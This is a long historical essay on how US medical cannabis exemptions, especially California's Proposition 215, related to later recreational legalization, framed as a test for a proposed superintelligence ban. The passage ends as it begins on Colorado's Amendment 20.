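# Medical cannabis exemptions and the road to recreational legalization in the United States, with a test of the same argument for an AI ban

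## Cannabis prohibition and its first medical exceptions, 1937–1995

Since 1996, forty US states have exempted medical use from their laws against cannabis, and by October 2026 twenty-four of those states had gone on to legalize recreational use. Legislators and voters exempt the sick because a ban that punishes cancer patients is hard to defend, but can an exemption meant to make a ban tolerable end up undoing it? An exemption is a wedge if it makes repeal of the whole prohibition more likely, whether or not anyone intended it to. Proposals to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds humans at all cognitive tasks, raise the same question if they exempt medical AI.

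For twenty years before California voters passed the first state exemption, Proposition 215, patients sought a legal supply of cannabis through the courts, state legislatures and above all federal agencies, but very few got one.

### Federal law, state law and the kinds of reform

None of the state laws passed against cannabis by 1937 forbade medical use, and neither did the federal Marihuana Tax Act of that year. The legal historian Grossman (2019), in *Life, Liberty, [and the Pursuit of Happiness]*, counts 22 states that had banned the sale of cannabis by 1931, and by 1937 every state had some law against it.

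Federal officials doubted that the Constitution let Congress ban cannabis outright, so they drafted a tax instead. Under the scheme described in *From Killer Weed to Popular Medicine* (Ferraiolo 2007), everyone who made, imported, sold or prescribed cannabis had to register and pay between $1 and $24 a year. Each transfer also required an official order form and a tax of $1 an ounce for a registered person or $100 an ounce for anyone else, which was far more than the drug cost. Violators risked a $2,000 fine, five years in prison, or both.

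Doctors could still prescribe cannabis under this law, but few wanted to. One pharmacists' representative told Congress that he would destroy his stock sooner than register and pay the tax. The tax ended a practice that had already nearly disappeared. Newer synthetic drugs worked as well or better, and by 1933 prescriptions had fallen about 97 percent from their peak, according to Grossman's figures. In the early 1940s the *U.S. Pharmacopoeia*, the standard list of recognized medicines, dropped cannabis. The earliest medical exemption thus fell out of use without weakening the prohibition, because hardly any patients wanted the drug.

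In 1969 the Supreme Court struck down the tax act, and in 1970 Congress passed the Controlled Substances Act, which sorts drugs into five schedules. Schedule I is for drugs with a high potential for abuse, no currently accepted medical use, and no accepted safety under medical supervision. Schedule II drugs also have a high potential for abuse, but doctors may prescribe them. Schedule III is for drugs with an accepted medical use and a lower potential for abuse. Congress put cocaine in Schedule II and cannabis in Schedule I, along with heroin and LSD. Cannabis's placement in Schedule I ended the medical exception in federal law, so doctors could no longer prescribe it and only approved researchers could lawfully obtain it.

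Each state also has its own drug laws, which it can narrow or repeal without federal approval, but it cannot lift the federal ban. *The End of the Red Queen's Race* (Stern and DiFonzo, 2009) describes the states that passed medical laws as acting in outright defiance of federal statute, and in 2005 the Supreme Court confirmed that federal power over commerce covers cannabis even in those states. A patient protected by state law may therefore still be committing a federal crime. Because a prescription would need federal authority, state exemptions came to rely on a doctor's recommendation, a statement that cannabis may help the patient.

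A medical exemption allows cannabis for medical purposes and leaves the ban in place for everyone else. Decriminalization removes the criminal penalties for possessing a small amount for any reason, but keeps sale illegal. Oregon decriminalized first, in 1973, when it cut the penalty for possessing less than an ounce to a civil fine of at most $100, and ten more states had followed by the end of the decade. Recreational legalization lets adults buy or possess cannabis without a medical reason. Only the medical exemption requires a government to decide who counts as a patient, and the early attempts all faced the further problem of where patients would get their cannabis.

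### Robert Randall and the federal patient program

Robert Randall was a 25-year-old aspiring speechwriter near Washington, D.C., who was losing his sight to glaucoma, a disease that raises the pressure inside the eye. One evening in late 1973 he smoked a joint and noticed that the haloes he usually saw around streetlights had disappeared. He continued treating himself, first with street cannabis and then with plants he grew on his deck. Police found the plants in the summer of 1975 and charged him with possession.

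Randall pleaded necessity, an old criminal law doctrine that excuses a crime if the defendant acted to prevent a greater harm and could not have done so in a less harmful way. Courts almost never accept it. At his trial in July 1976, Randall's own ophthalmologist testified for him, and his lawyer submitted a deposition from the researcher who had first studied the effect of cannabis on eye pressure. Judge James Washington acquitted him that December, finding that other drugs had stopped working and that surgery offered a slim chance of success with a serious risk of immediate blindness. He weighed the loss of Randall's sight against a harm from private use that he called "slight, speculative, and undemonstrable."

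An acquittal of this kind helps one defendant after an arrest, but it doesn't supply any cannabis. Florida courts also accepted the defense for a glaucoma patient in 1988 and, on appeal in 1991, for a married couple with AIDS who had grown two plants behind their trailer. But in 1991 the highest court of Massachusetts refused it to Joseph Hutchins, a Navy veteran with a life-threatening autoimmune disease, because relieving his symptoms would not clearly outweigh the potential harm to the public. Most courts afterwards took the Massachusetts view, so patients would need a statute to protect them.

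Randall had meanwhile started getting cannabis from the federal government. The University of Mississippi grew research cannabis under a federal contract, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could clear its use as an "investigational new drug," the permit under which doctors test unapproved medicines. In November 1976, a month before the acquittal, an ophthalmologist gave Randall 45 government cigarettes under such a permit. Officials wanted him to keep quiet, but he kept talking to reporters. When his doctor left Washington in 1978, the agencies were slow to transfer the "study" to another physician. Randall sued, the government settled within weeks, and the FDA set up a "compassionate" version of the permit that other patients could apply for.

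Few patients joined the program, because each patient's doctor had to take on the paperwork of a drug investigation. The second patient entered only in 1980, with help from the Alliance for Cannabis Therapeutics, which Randall and his partner Alice O'Leary had just founded. At the end of 1990, after the FDA had approved seven people in a single day, the program had about fifteen members. In February 1991, Randall began sending partly completed forms to AIDS patients and their doctors, and applications rose sharply. By June, the Public Health Service had announced plans to phase out the program. Its head, James Mason, said the program sent a "bad signal" in the fight against drug abuse. The program closed to new patients in 1992. Those already enrolled kept their supply, and by 2019 two of them were left.

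Federal officials tolerated the exemption for over a decade while it served a handful of people, then closed it within months of the first sign that thousands might use it. They could close it because it rested on their own discretion, not a statute. Mason told patients to take capsules of synthetic THC, the main psychoactive compound in cannabis, which the FDA had approved in 1985 for nausea from chemotherapy. Many patients found that the capsules were weaker and slower than smoked cannabis and that the dose was harder to control, and patients who were vomiting badly could not keep them down.

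### The state research laws and the rescheduling petition

State legislatures were much more receptive to medical cannabis. New Mexico passed a medical-use law in 1978, and twenty other states followed within two years, according to *High in America*, the journalist Anderson's history of the cannabis lobby. Grossman counts 34 states with such laws by the end of the 1980s, including both conservative and liberal ones.

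Far fewer states supplied cannabis than passed these laws. Some laws only declared that cannabis had, or might have, medical value. About seventeen states set up research programs with FDA permits, but only between six and ten ever gave cannabis to a patient. All of the programs depended on the federal farm in Mississippi, and the federal government eventually stopped supplying them. Patients could also buy cannabis on the street more easily than enroll in a study. States began to repeal the laws or let them lapse, and by 1990 only the few people in the FDA's compassionate program were smoking cannabis legally in the United States.

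In 1981 four Republicans, including Newt Gingrich, introduced a bill in Congress that Randall had helped write. It would have moved cannabis to Schedule II and created a supply for patients with diseases that threatened their life or sight. More than seventy members of both parties signed on. Gingrich withdrew his support in 1983, telling Randall that the factual case was sustainable "but the cultural case is not." Henry Waxman, the Democrat who chaired the relevant subcommittee, never scheduled a hearing.

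The executive branch can also change a drug's schedule without Congress. In May 1972 the National Organization for the Reform of Marijuana Laws (NORML), which the lawyer Keith Stroup had founded two years earlier, petitioned with two other groups to have cannabis moved to a less restrictive schedule or removed from the act. The petition passed between agencies and courts for fourteen years before the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) ordered hearings. Its administrative law judge, Francis Young, took evidence around the country. In his September 1988 ruling, he called cannabis "one of the safest therapeutically active substances known to man" and concluded that the law required moving it to Schedule II. He found that many doctors accepted it for treating nausea from chemotherapy, and that a significant minority accepted it for muscle spasms from multiple sclerosis. He declined to find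 the same for glaucoma, the disease Randall had.

Young's ruling was only a recommendation, and the head of the DEA rejected it on December 29, 1989. A federal appeals court questioned his reasoning and sent the case back. The DEA rejected the recommendation again in 1992, and the court upheld that decision in 1994.

The two sides disagreed about what "accepted medical use" means. Young looked at what practicing doctors accepted. The DEA's test, which the court approved, required adequate and well-controlled studies, in effect the same large trials that the FDA demands before it approves a new drug. Cannabis stayed in Schedule I for lack of such trials. Nobody had run them on smoked cannabis, in large part because Schedule I made them very hard to run. Researchers needed extra permits and could get the drug from only one farm. The FDA also wanted identical doses from a plant that varies,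 and no company would pay for trials of something it could not patent.

Much of the demand for medical cannabis was still unmet. In a 1991 survey, more than 44 percent of oncologists reported that they had recommended smoked cannabis to at least one chemotherapy patient, though none of them could prescribe it. Ferraiolo argues that advocates turned to ballot initiatives because such institutions were closed to them.

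### Where the wedge claim comes from

Prohibitionists had made the same charge about whisky. National alcohol prohibition, which began in 1920, let doctors prescribe liquor under permit, and the strictest "drys" saw the campaign for medicinal alcohol as a wedge against prohibition. A California appeals court wrote in 1923 that it was "a matter of common notoriety" that medical sales helped people evade the law. But Grossman records that some of the New York physicians who sued over the limits on prescriptions fervently supported prohibiting drinking for pleasure. The physicians lost in the Supreme Court in 1926.

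The timing of the medical cannabis laws could easily lead an opponent to conclude that NORML had found a softer way to pursue legalization. Decriminalization stalled after Nebraska's law of 1978, and support for legalization in the Gallup poll fell from 28 percent in 1977 to about 16 percent in the late 1980s. In the same years, states passed dozens of medical cannabis laws. In 1980, Anderson called the medical issue virtually the only bright spot for a demoralized NORML.

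Stroup seemed to say so himself. By the usual account, he told the *Emory Wheel*, Emory University's student newspaper, in 1979 that NORML was trying to get cannabis reclassified medically and would then be "using the issue as a red herring to give marijuana a good name." HuffPost quotes the remark with an aside about winning over at least twenty states that year for chemotherapy patients. The Media Awareness Project's *Souder Battles Fraudulent Marijuana Capitalists*, a repost of an opponent's opinion piece, omits the aside and adds a sentence in which Stroup compares the tactic to his enemies' use of drug paraphernalia laws.

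The student paper is the earliest source anyone cites, but both pieces that quote the remark are later works by critics of NORML, and neither reproduces the article. Still, the remark is probably genuine in substance. The opinion writer claims to have come across it in the student paper, and the two versions differ as they would if each writer had copied a different part of a longer text. The details also fit the place and year, since medical laws were then spreading at about that pace and parents in Atlanta were leading a national campaign against paraphernalia shops. *The Red Herring*, a recent Wyoming Liberty Group blog post that uses the remark against medical cannabis in Wyoming, reports that NORML has since disavowed it. The remark is limited evidence because it is one man's boast to a student reporter, and by early 1980 Stroup chaired NORML's board while a successor ran the organization.

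In January 2000 the *New York Times* interviewed Ethan Nadelmann, director of the Lindesmith Center, a drug policy institute, about the charge by President Clinton's drug czar, Barry McCaffrey, that medical cannabis was a stalking horse for legalization. Asked whether it would help lead toward marijuana legalization, Nadelmann said, "I hope so." Two years later the DEA quoted his answer as evidence that the medical campaign was "a tactical maneuver in an overall strategy to completely legalize all drugs." The answer does not support so strong a claim, because Nadelmann was speaking only of marijuana, and he could have hoped that medical cannabis would lead to legalization while also wanting it for its own sake.

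Many people wanted only medical access. Robert Stephan, the Republican attorney general of Kansas from 1979 to 1995, had lymphoma and supported medical cannabis from 1983, but said he was "in no way advocating drug legalization." Randall accepted NORML's money and advice for his trial, but he came to believe that the legalizers were exploiting patients. In November 1994 he refused to join their "National Medical Marijuana Day," partly because he did not want sick people used as props. He thought it was logical to support medical access without legalization, and told the magazine *Reason* in 1993 that nobody thinks it odd that Valium is illegal without a prescription.

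Some legalizers thought the medical route was a mistake. Reason's *Selling Pot*, the article in which Randall made that comparison, described their debate when most expected the new Clinton administration to grant medical access soon. Kevin Zeese, a former head of NORML, feared that it would take "a lot of the steam" out of the legalization movement. Decriminalization had already removed one group of sympathetic victims, the middle-class college students who used to go to jail. On this view, medical access would help keep prohibition in place by removing another, the cancer and AIDS patients. In a 2001 letter quoted by Grossman, Stroup described a related worry that the medical debate might draw attention away from the question NORML preferred, whether to legalize cannabis for everyone.

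Richard Cowan, who ran NORML in 1993, predicted that medical access would change the whole argument over cannabis, because hundreds of thousands of people would be using it legally and could talk about its effects without fear. The Harvard psychiatrist Lester Grinspoon thought a medical system could not work in practice. He told Reason that everybody would go to the doctor with a backache, and that doctors would not want to decide who qualified for the exemption. He concluded that legalization was the way to get medical access, since a later administration could always take back what an agency had granted.

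So legalizers disagreed about the effect of a medical exemption even when they agreed on the goal. They did learn to be discreet. In October 1996, a week before California voted, Zeese advised fellow reformers that even if they saw Proposition 215 as a step toward full legalization, "it is a mistake to say so publicly." Because he was writing to allies, his warning is better evidence than the red herring remark that some reformers privately hoped medical access would lead to full legalization. But by then the medical campaign already had a large following of its own, mostly because of AIDS.

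### AIDS and Proposition P

People with AIDS smoked cannabis to treat the nausea, pain, and loss of appetite and weight caused by the disease and its treatments. There were many of them, and they did not have long to live. In San Francisco, many lived close together in the Castro, a largely gay neighborhood with a long record of political organizing. Mary Jane Rathbun, a former waitress whom newspapers called "Brownie Mary," gave them free cannabis brownies and became nationally known for her arrests.

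Dennis Peron had sold cannabis in the same neighborhood in the 1970s and had favored full legalization since then. In January 1990 police raided his house, found four ounces and arrested him for intent to sell. His partner, Jonathan West, was in the last stages of AIDS and weighed 85 pounds. West testified that the cannabis was his, and the judge dismissed the case. West died the next week. Peron then put his effort into medical cannabis. It is hard to say whether he did so to advance legalization or out of grief, which makes him difficult to classify in the dispute over intent.

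In 1991 he helped write Proposition P, a San Francisco ballot measure that endorsed the medical use of cannabis on prescription, and led the volunteers who gathered the signatures. It passed that November with 80 percent of the vote, five months after the federal government announced the end of its patient program. The measure had no legal force, but in August 1992 the city's Board of Supervisors urged the mayor, the police and the district attorney to give the "lowest priority" to arresting and prosecuting people who grew or possessed medical cannabis for their own use.

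## California's open-ended exemption, 1996–2008

### The buyers' club and the campaign for Proposition 215

Peron opened the San Francisco Cannabis Buyers' Club in the early 1990s, before state law changed. By 1996 it was selling cannabis to thousands of members from a large building on Market Street. Members had to show a doctor's note. On August 4, 1996, three months before the vote on Proposition 215, state narcotics agents raided the club and closed it. The office of Attorney General Dan Lungren said that undercover agents had got in with false notes. Californians could therefore see how a medical exemption worked in practice, and how people could abuse it, before they voted on one.

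The legislature had twice passed medical cannabis bills, and Governor Pete Wilson had vetoed both. The 1995 bill, by Assemblyman John Vasconcellos, covered only AIDS, cancer, glaucoma and multiple sclerosis. Peron and a few allies then wrote an initiative with no such limit. Unlike Vasconcellos, they did not have to bargain over the wording with legislators or a governor.

Peron's volunteers fell behind in collecting signatures, and early in 1996 Nadelmann helped bring in the financier George Soros and the insurance executive Peter Lewis, who each gave about half a million dollars. Bill Zimmerman, a professional campaign manager, used the money to pay signature gatherers and then to buy advertising, which featured patients, doctors and nurses and left out Peron and his club. The donors and Zimmerman arrived after the text was final, so the open-ended wording came from the activists around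 Peron.

The state ballot pamphlet printed the California Attorney General's *Medical Use of Marijuana. Initiative Statute* with arguments from both sides. Two San Francisco cancer specialists and an Orange County nurse signed the argument in favor. They wrote about chemotherapy patients who could not stop vomiting, asked why doctors could prescribe morphine but not cannabis, and promised that recreational use "would still be against the law." James Canter, a testicular cancer survivor, added that cannabis had let him finish chemotherapy after the standard drugs failed.

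The opponents, who included a former president of the sheriffs' association and the president of the district attorneys' association, called the measure "a cruel hoax" and "a scam concocted and financed by drug legalization advocates." They warned that the words "any other illness" could include "stress, headaches, upset stomach, insomnia, a stiff neck . . . or just about anything." They also pointed out that the measure set no minimum age or quantity limit and required no medical examination.

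Supporters answered the objections about quantity and children, but not the one about "any other illness." Vasconcellos argued that irresponsible legislation would never have won support from both parties, as his own bill had. But his bill, unlike the initiative, covered only a fixed list of diseases.

Proposition 215 passed with about 56 percent of the vote. *Who says you can't change the world?*, a web page by one of the campaign's organizers, notes that it won more votes in California than President Clinton did. The warning about the loophole appeared in the official pamphlet, so it is hard to argue that the drafters hid the clause from voters. But the advertising was about dying patients, and nobody knows how many voters would have supported cannabis for insomnia.

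Soon after the vote, Peron said, "I believe all marijuana use is medical—except for kids." Larkin (2018), in *Introduction to a Debate*, cites the remark from a *New York Times* editorial that December as a sign that the sponsors had hoped anyone could get a recommendation. Larkin, a legal scholar at the conservative Heritage Foundation, has also said that many Americans see medical initiatives as a "Trojan Horse." Peron's remark only partly fits that description, because someone who believes all adult use is medical is not using patients as a cover for another goal. But a law based on that belief would come close to legalizing marijuana for adults.

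### The text and its gaps

A single sentence of *Proposition 215* (1996) changes the criminal law. It exempts patients and their "primary caregivers" from the state's bans on possessing and growing cannabis if they possess or grow it for the patient's personal medical purposes on the "written or oral recommendation or approval of a physician." Another clause protects doctors from any state punishment for recommending cannabis.

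A separate statement of purposes declares that "seriously ill Californians" have a right to use cannabis when a doctor has determined that it would benefit their health. It lists AIDS, cancer, glaucoma, anorexia, migraine, arthritis, spasticity, chronic pain and "any other illness for which marijuana provides relief."

Because of that last phrase, the list of eight illnesses excludes nobody. A closed list would require a disease that someone else can check, but here the test is whether cannabis helps, and often the only evidence is the patient's own report. Doctors also mostly have to take a patient's word for two of the listed conditions, chronic pain and migraine. The word "seriously" might have limited who qualified, but the sentence that lifts the bans does not repeat it, and the measure gave no official the job of enforcing it.

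A doctor's recommendation could be oral, and the Legislative Analyst's Office told voters in *Proposition 215* (1996) that the measure required no prescription or record-keeping. The Medical Board of California, which licenses doctors, supplied some of the missing rules in January 1997 and restated them in May 2004, in a statement reprinted in its *Medical Marijuana* (2010). A doctor should take a history, examine the patient in person, make a treatment plan, discuss side effects, keep records and review the case at least once a year. But the board told doctors that they did not have to keep to the conditions named in the measure or wait until standard drugs had failed. If no clinical trials existed, they could rely on their own experience or on "credible patient reports." The rules governed how a doctor should reach a decision but did not narrow the range of illnesses.

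The measure defines a primary caregiver as someone the patient designates who "has consistently assumed responsibility for the housing, health, or safety" of the patient. The drafters seem to have had in mind a spouse or nurse who grows cannabis for someone too ill to garden. The buyers' clubs instead had every member name the club as caregiver. A state appeals court rejected this practice in a 1997 case against Peron, ruling that selling someone cannabis does not amount to taking consistent responsibility for that person's health.

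That left most patients without a lawful source, because the measure kept the state's ban on selling cannabis. Supporters wrote in the pamphlet that patients would grow their own "simply because federal laws prevent the sale of marijuana," and a state initiative could not change those laws. The measure encouraged the federal and state governments to work out a plan for "safe and affordable distribution," but they produced no joint plan.

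It also set no limit on how much cannabis a patient could have and created no register of patients. A police officer who found plants in a garden could not look up whether the owner was a patient. San Francisco's district attorney, Terence Hallinan, had assured voters in the pamphlet that officers could still arrest anyone, and that patients would have a defense in court. A patient with AIDS could therefore be handcuffed and lose the plants before getting to prove that they were for medical use.

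In 2003 the legislature passed Senate Bill 420, by Vasconcellos and Assemblyman Mark Leno, to deal with these problems. From January 2004, counties could issue identification cards, and police could not normally arrest a cardholder for possessing, growing or transporting cannabis within the statute's limits. A patient could have eight ounces of dried cannabis and either six mature or twelve immature plants, or more if a doctor advised it or a county allowed it. A caregiver could serve several patients only if they all lived in the caregiver's city or county. A hospice or clinic could designate up to three employees as caregivers.

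The statute also defined "serious medical condition." It listed eleven, adding severe nausea, seizures and wasting to most of the illnesses named in 1996. Instead of "any other illness," it covered any other chronic or persistent symptom that substantially limits a major life activity or that, left untreated, may seriously harm the patient's safety or physical or mental health. This test was narrower, but it applied only to people who wanted a card, and under the statute nobody needed a card to claim the protection of Proposition 215.

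The legislature could not have done much more. Under the California constitution, legislators cannot amend a voter initiative without voter approval unless the initiative permits it, and Proposition 215 did not. They could add protections for patients but not remove those the voters had approved, so the quantity limits in the 2003 statute failed. Courts had already allowed any amount "reasonably related" to the patient's medical need, and *Medical Marijuana Program Act, State Patient ID System, Safe Harbor, Collective Defense*, an advocate's guide to the statute, maintains that this rule still prevailed over the limits. In 2010 the California Supreme Court agreed that the limits could not restrict a patient's defense under the initiative.

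Dispensaries gained the most from the new statute. It protected patients and caregivers who grew cannabis "collectively or cooperatively" for medical purposes, although it did not authorize anyone to grow or distribute it for profit. Dispensaries organized as collectives and signed up each customer as a member at the counter. In August 2008 the state attorney general issued guidelines accepting that a properly run storefront collective might be lawful. Stern and DiFonzo report that southern California alone had about 400 dispensaries by then. They quote medical cannabis advocate Scott Imler's complaint that much of what California now had was "basically pot dealers in storefronts."

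In a letter reproduced in *California Senate Bill 420 (HS 11362.7)*, Vasconcellos and Leno described the people their bill would protect as "tens of thousands of ill Californians." Within four years, estimates of the number with a doctor's recommendation ran from 250,000 to 350,000, far more than the two had expected.

### How doctors became the gatekeepers

Proposition 215 called for a doctor's "recommendation" rather than a prescription, which kept the exemption outside federal prescription law. Doctors need a DEA registration to prescribe controlled drugs, and even with one they cannot prescribe cannabis. Arizona voters passed a medical measure on the same day, but it relied on prescriptions, so it did almost nothing for patients.

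A doctor's recommendation in California is a statement of opinion, not an instruction to a pharmacist, and state law treats the patient differently because of it. Federal officials saw no real difference between recommending and prescribing. At the end of 1996 the Clinton administration announced that the DEA would revoke the registration of any doctor who recommended a Schedule I drug. Doctors also need that registration to prescribe controlled drugs such as morphine and codeine, so losing it would end many careers. In a somewhat milder letter to medical associations in February 1997, federal officials wrote that doctors could discuss the risks and alleged benefits of cannabis. But doctors who gave a patient a statement "in order to enable" an illegal purchase risked prosecution, exclusion from Medicare and Medicaid, and the loss of their registration.

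A group of doctors and patients, led by the San Francisco AIDS physician Marcus Conant, sued early in 1997. That April, a federal judge temporarily barred the government from punishing doctors, and another judge made the order permanent in September 2000. The Ninth Circuit upheld it in *Conant v. Walters* (2002). The ruling barred the government from revoking a doctor's registration, or even opening an investigation, merely because the doctor had recommended cannabis on the basis of "a sincere medical judgment."

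The court based this on free speech. The federal policy punished doctors for the opinion that cannabis would probably help a given patient, but left them free to express the opposite one. The policy was also vague, because whether a conversation counted as a "recommendation" depended on how the patient understood it. Under the ruling, a doctor who specifically intends to give a patient the means of getting cannabis is still aiding and abetting a federal crime, but merely expecting the patient to buy some is not enough.

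In *Walters v. Conant* (2003), its petition to the Supreme Court, the Department of Justice attacked that distinction. It argued that because Proposition 215 made possession lawful only with a doctor's recommendation, the recommendation had "legally operative effect" and could not be mere advice. It is hard to dispute that patients used their letters this way. The courts had answered that a patient might instead use a recommendation to join a federally approved study or to petition the government to change the law. But the federal patient program had been closed to new patients for a decade, and few people would see a doctor in order to petition the government. *A Misapplication of Free Speech Rights*, a law review comment on the case, called the majority's reasoning "disguised policy-making."

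Judge Alex Kozinski, who agreed with the result, wrote that California relies on doctors "to define the line between legal and illegal marijuana use." If the federal government frightened doctors into silence, it would disable the exemption and in effect force the state to keep cannabis illegal for everyone. The Constitution forbids Congress to commandeer the states in that way. Under this argument, a doctor's recommendation can have all the legal effect the government complained of, because that effect is only on state law. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in October 2003.

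Kozinski also described the exemption as a narrow one for the "small group" of patients who may benefit. In practice, how narrow it was depended on which doctors were willing to take part. He had observed that doctors had little to gain and much to lose from recommending cannabis, so only the most foolish or committed would do it under the federal threat. The court order removed the worst of that threat, but many doctors still stayed away. The committed ones, and others who saw a business in it, set up practices that did little besides evaluate people who wanted a recommendation. The Medical Board allowed doctors who were not treating a patient's illness to recommend cannabis after consulting the treating doctor or obtaining the patient's records. It also advised doctors to review patients at least yearly, which brought patients back for renewals.

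These clinics had little reason to refuse applicants, who paid them and could go to another clinic if refused. Under federal law, a doctor who helped a patient get cannabis would be aiding and abetting a crime, so doctors could approve its use but had no control over the strength or amount that a dispensary sold.

A small number of doctors approved a very large share of patients. *Medical Marijuana in California, 1996-2006* (Mikuriya, Hergenrather and colleagues, 2007), published in a journal for doctors who recommend cannabis, reported a survey answered by about thirty of them. Tod Mikuriya was a psychiatrist who had helped draft Proposition 215. According to Beyond THC's *Implications of the Survey* (2014), the thirty had approved around 160,000 patients, an average of more than 5,000 each. In Oregon, which kept a register, a similar number of specialists had issued 45 percent of all approvals.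 If the same share held in California, the statewide total would be about 350,000. This estimate is rough because Oregon did not accept mood disorders as a reason for using cannabis, but a count of letters filed with an agency issuing identification cards gave a similar figure.

### Who applied

Doctors' records are the best evidence of who used the open-ended clause. The largest study, *Long term marijuana users seeking medical cannabis in California (2001–2007)* (O'Connell and Bou-Matar, 2007), covers 4,117 people who sought a recommendation between November 2001 and June 2007, most of them from the San Francisco Bay Area. Thomas O'Connell, a doctor in Oakland, interviewed all of them. He developed his questions as he went, so many of the results cover only part of the group.

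The applicants had a median age of 32, and some 77 percent were male. Among the roughly 2,600 whose work status the authors classified, fewer than 4 percent were disabled. Of 3,038 applicants whom O'Connell asked about their first use of cannabis, 88 percent had tried it before the age of 19. Almost 90 percent of those he asked about current use smoked daily or nearly so, and most used between an eighth and a quarter of an ounce a week. Nearly all were already regular users who wanted a doctor to approve what they were doing, rather than patients trying a new medicine on a doctor's advice.

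*An Analysis of Applicants Presenting to a Medical Marijuana Specialty Practice* (Nunberg, Kilmer and colleagues, 2011) examined the records and questionnaires of 1,655 consecutive applicants at nine specialty practices across California in the summer of 2006. Very few had cancer, HIV/AIDS, glaucoma or multiple sclerosis. Most came with chronic pain, a mental health condition or insomnia, and half said they were using cannabis in place of prescription drugs. *Who Are Medical Marijuana Patients?* (Reinarman, Nunberg and colleagues, 2011) covered 1,746 patients, also from nine clinics, and found that doctors most often recommended cannabis for pain, insomnia and anxiety. The two studies share an author and probably many of the same patients, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent studies would be.

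The opponents of 1996 had been right about what the measure's wording would allow. They had listed insomnia and stress, which is close to anxiety. *Why Do People Use Medical Marijuana* (2018), a paper on an anti-drug group's website, notes that the campaign had been associated mainly with cancer, AIDS and glaucoma, and questions whether the patients for whom such programs were promoted are the ones using them. The studies of clinic patients may exaggerate the contrast, because a cancer patient could get a recommendation from her own oncologist and never appear in them.

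Critics such as Larkin conclude that most applicants were recreational users with a medical pretext. The age, sex and long histories of cannabis use of O'Connell's applicants fit that conclusion. A healthy 25-year-old who smoked every evening had an obvious reason to pay for a letter that protected him from prosecution, and he could easily claim to have a bad back.

O'Connell and Bou-Matar interpreted the same histories as self-medication. On their account, most applicants had begun using cannabis as teenagers and continued because it relieved anxiety or low mood, often without thinking of it as treatment, and later found that it also helped with physical pain. Many of the younger men had been treated or evaluated for attention deficit disorder as children. A construction estimator said he did his best work after two puffs and his morning coffee. Of 1,214 applicants asked about alcohol, 87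 percent were drinking less than half as much as they once had. A doctor writing for Beyond THC (2014) made a similar case for his "seemingly able-bodied young men," who he said had histories of serious trouble at school, at work or with addictive drugs.

Little of this evidence favors one reading over the other. People often drink less as they get older, and someone who enjoys cannabis may prefer it to beer. Half said they had replaced prescription drugs, which is somewhat stronger evidence of self-medication, because people without symptoms have little reason to take them. But they said so on forms that would help decide whether they got a recommendation. The researchers also had a stake in the findings. The survey by Mikuriya and colleagues lists both O'Connell and Nunberg among the recommending doctors, and O'Connell concluded that the law should allow cannabis to all chronic users who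 had found it beneficial.

A better design would compare the applicants with equally heavy users who never applied, and have doctors with no stake in the outcome diagnose both groups. None of the three studies did this. They rely on what people told a doctor whose approval they wanted, so they cannot distinguish real symptoms from rehearsed ones. They also cannot show whether a man who sleeps badly without cannabis had insomnia before he started smoking or has it because he is used to smoking every night.

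A later survey avoids part of this problem because any adult in California could by then buy cannabis without a medical reason. *Medicinal and combined medicinal/recreational cannabis use in California* (Ageze, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2025) reports on 4,020 current users surveyed in the winter of 2022–2023. About 61 percent of all users said they used cannabis medicinally, and 43 percent said they used it both medicinally and recreationally. Among those who reported only medicinal use, 42 percent wanted to feel the high. These results count against the view that people mostly invented medical reasons for the doctor. They also suggest that many applicants in the 2000s may have been both patients and recreational users, a combination the law had no category for.

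The open-ended clause gave hundreds of thousands of people who had been breaking state law a defense to it. The prohibition shrank by the same amount whether their reasons for using cannabis were good or bad. Most of O'Connell's applicants had been smoking for years, so the clause seems to have protected existing users more than it created new ones.

### The Supreme Court rulings of 2001 and 2005

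In January 1998 the federal government sued the Oakland Cannabis Buyers' Cooperative and several other clubs. The cooperative pleaded medical necessity, the defense that had won Robert Randall an acquittal in 1976, and the Ninth Circuit thought it might succeed. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed in May 2001. It held that Congress, by putting cannabis in Schedule I, had decided that the drug had no medical benefit worth an exception outside approved research, and that courts could not reconsider that decision for people who grow or distribute it. The cooperative had to stop supplying cannabis but went on issuing identification cards to patients.

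*Gonzales v. Raich*, decided in June 2005, concerned two patients who neither bought nor sold cannabis, whereas the Oakland case had concerned a supplier. Diane Monson grew six plants at home for her back pain. In August 2002 county deputies and federal agents came to her house. The deputies concluded that the plants were legal under California law, but after a three-hour standoff the federal agents destroyed them. Angel Raich, who had a brain tumor and other serious illnesses, got her cannabis free from two caregivers. The women argued that Congress's power over interstate commerce did not extend to plants that never left the state or entered a market.

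The Court ruled against them by six votes to three. Congress may regulate even home-grown cannabis if such growing, taken as a whole, could affect the national market, and the majority thought that some of the cannabis grown for patients would reach that market. In support, Justice John Paul Stevens cited the open-ended clause, observing that the words "any other illness" were broad enough for even a scrupulous doctor to conclude that some recreational use was therapeutic, and that some doctors are unscrupulous. The breadth of California's exemption thus helped defeat the patients' argument that they were a small, separate class that Congress could safely leave alone.

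Neither ruling struck down Proposition 215, because both concerned only federal law. State and local police make nearly all cannabis arrests in the United States, so a Californian with a recommendation and a few plants had little to fear unless federal agents pursued the case. Those agents mostly targeted dispensaries. In July 2007 the DEA raided and closed ten in Los Angeles, and raids in Orange County and San Diego followed in the summer of 2008. Hundreds of other dispensaries stayed open. Yet California voters rejected recreational legalization in 2010 and did not pass it until 2016, twenty years after Proposition 215.

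## From patient registry to recreational market in Colorado and Washington, 1998–2012

Colorado and Washington voted to legalize recreational cannabis on the same day in November 2012, four years before California did. Colorado is a good test of whether California's exemption widened only because its drafters left it open-ended. Colorado's constitution listed the qualifying conditions, limited quantities and required a state registry of patients, yet the number of patients under the exemption grew from a few hundred to more than 100,000.

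### Amendment 20

Americans for Medical Rights, a national group that grew out of the Proposition 215 campaign, sponsored the Colorado measure through a local subsidiary. The measure first reached the ballot in 1998, amid a dispute over whether it had enough signatures. The Colorado Supreme Court then placed it on the November 2000 ballot, according to National Families in Action's *A Guide to Drug-Related State Ballot Initiatives*. It passed with 53.5 percent of the vote, according to Ballotpedia's *Colorado Amendment 20, Medical Usage of Marijuana Initiative (2000)*.

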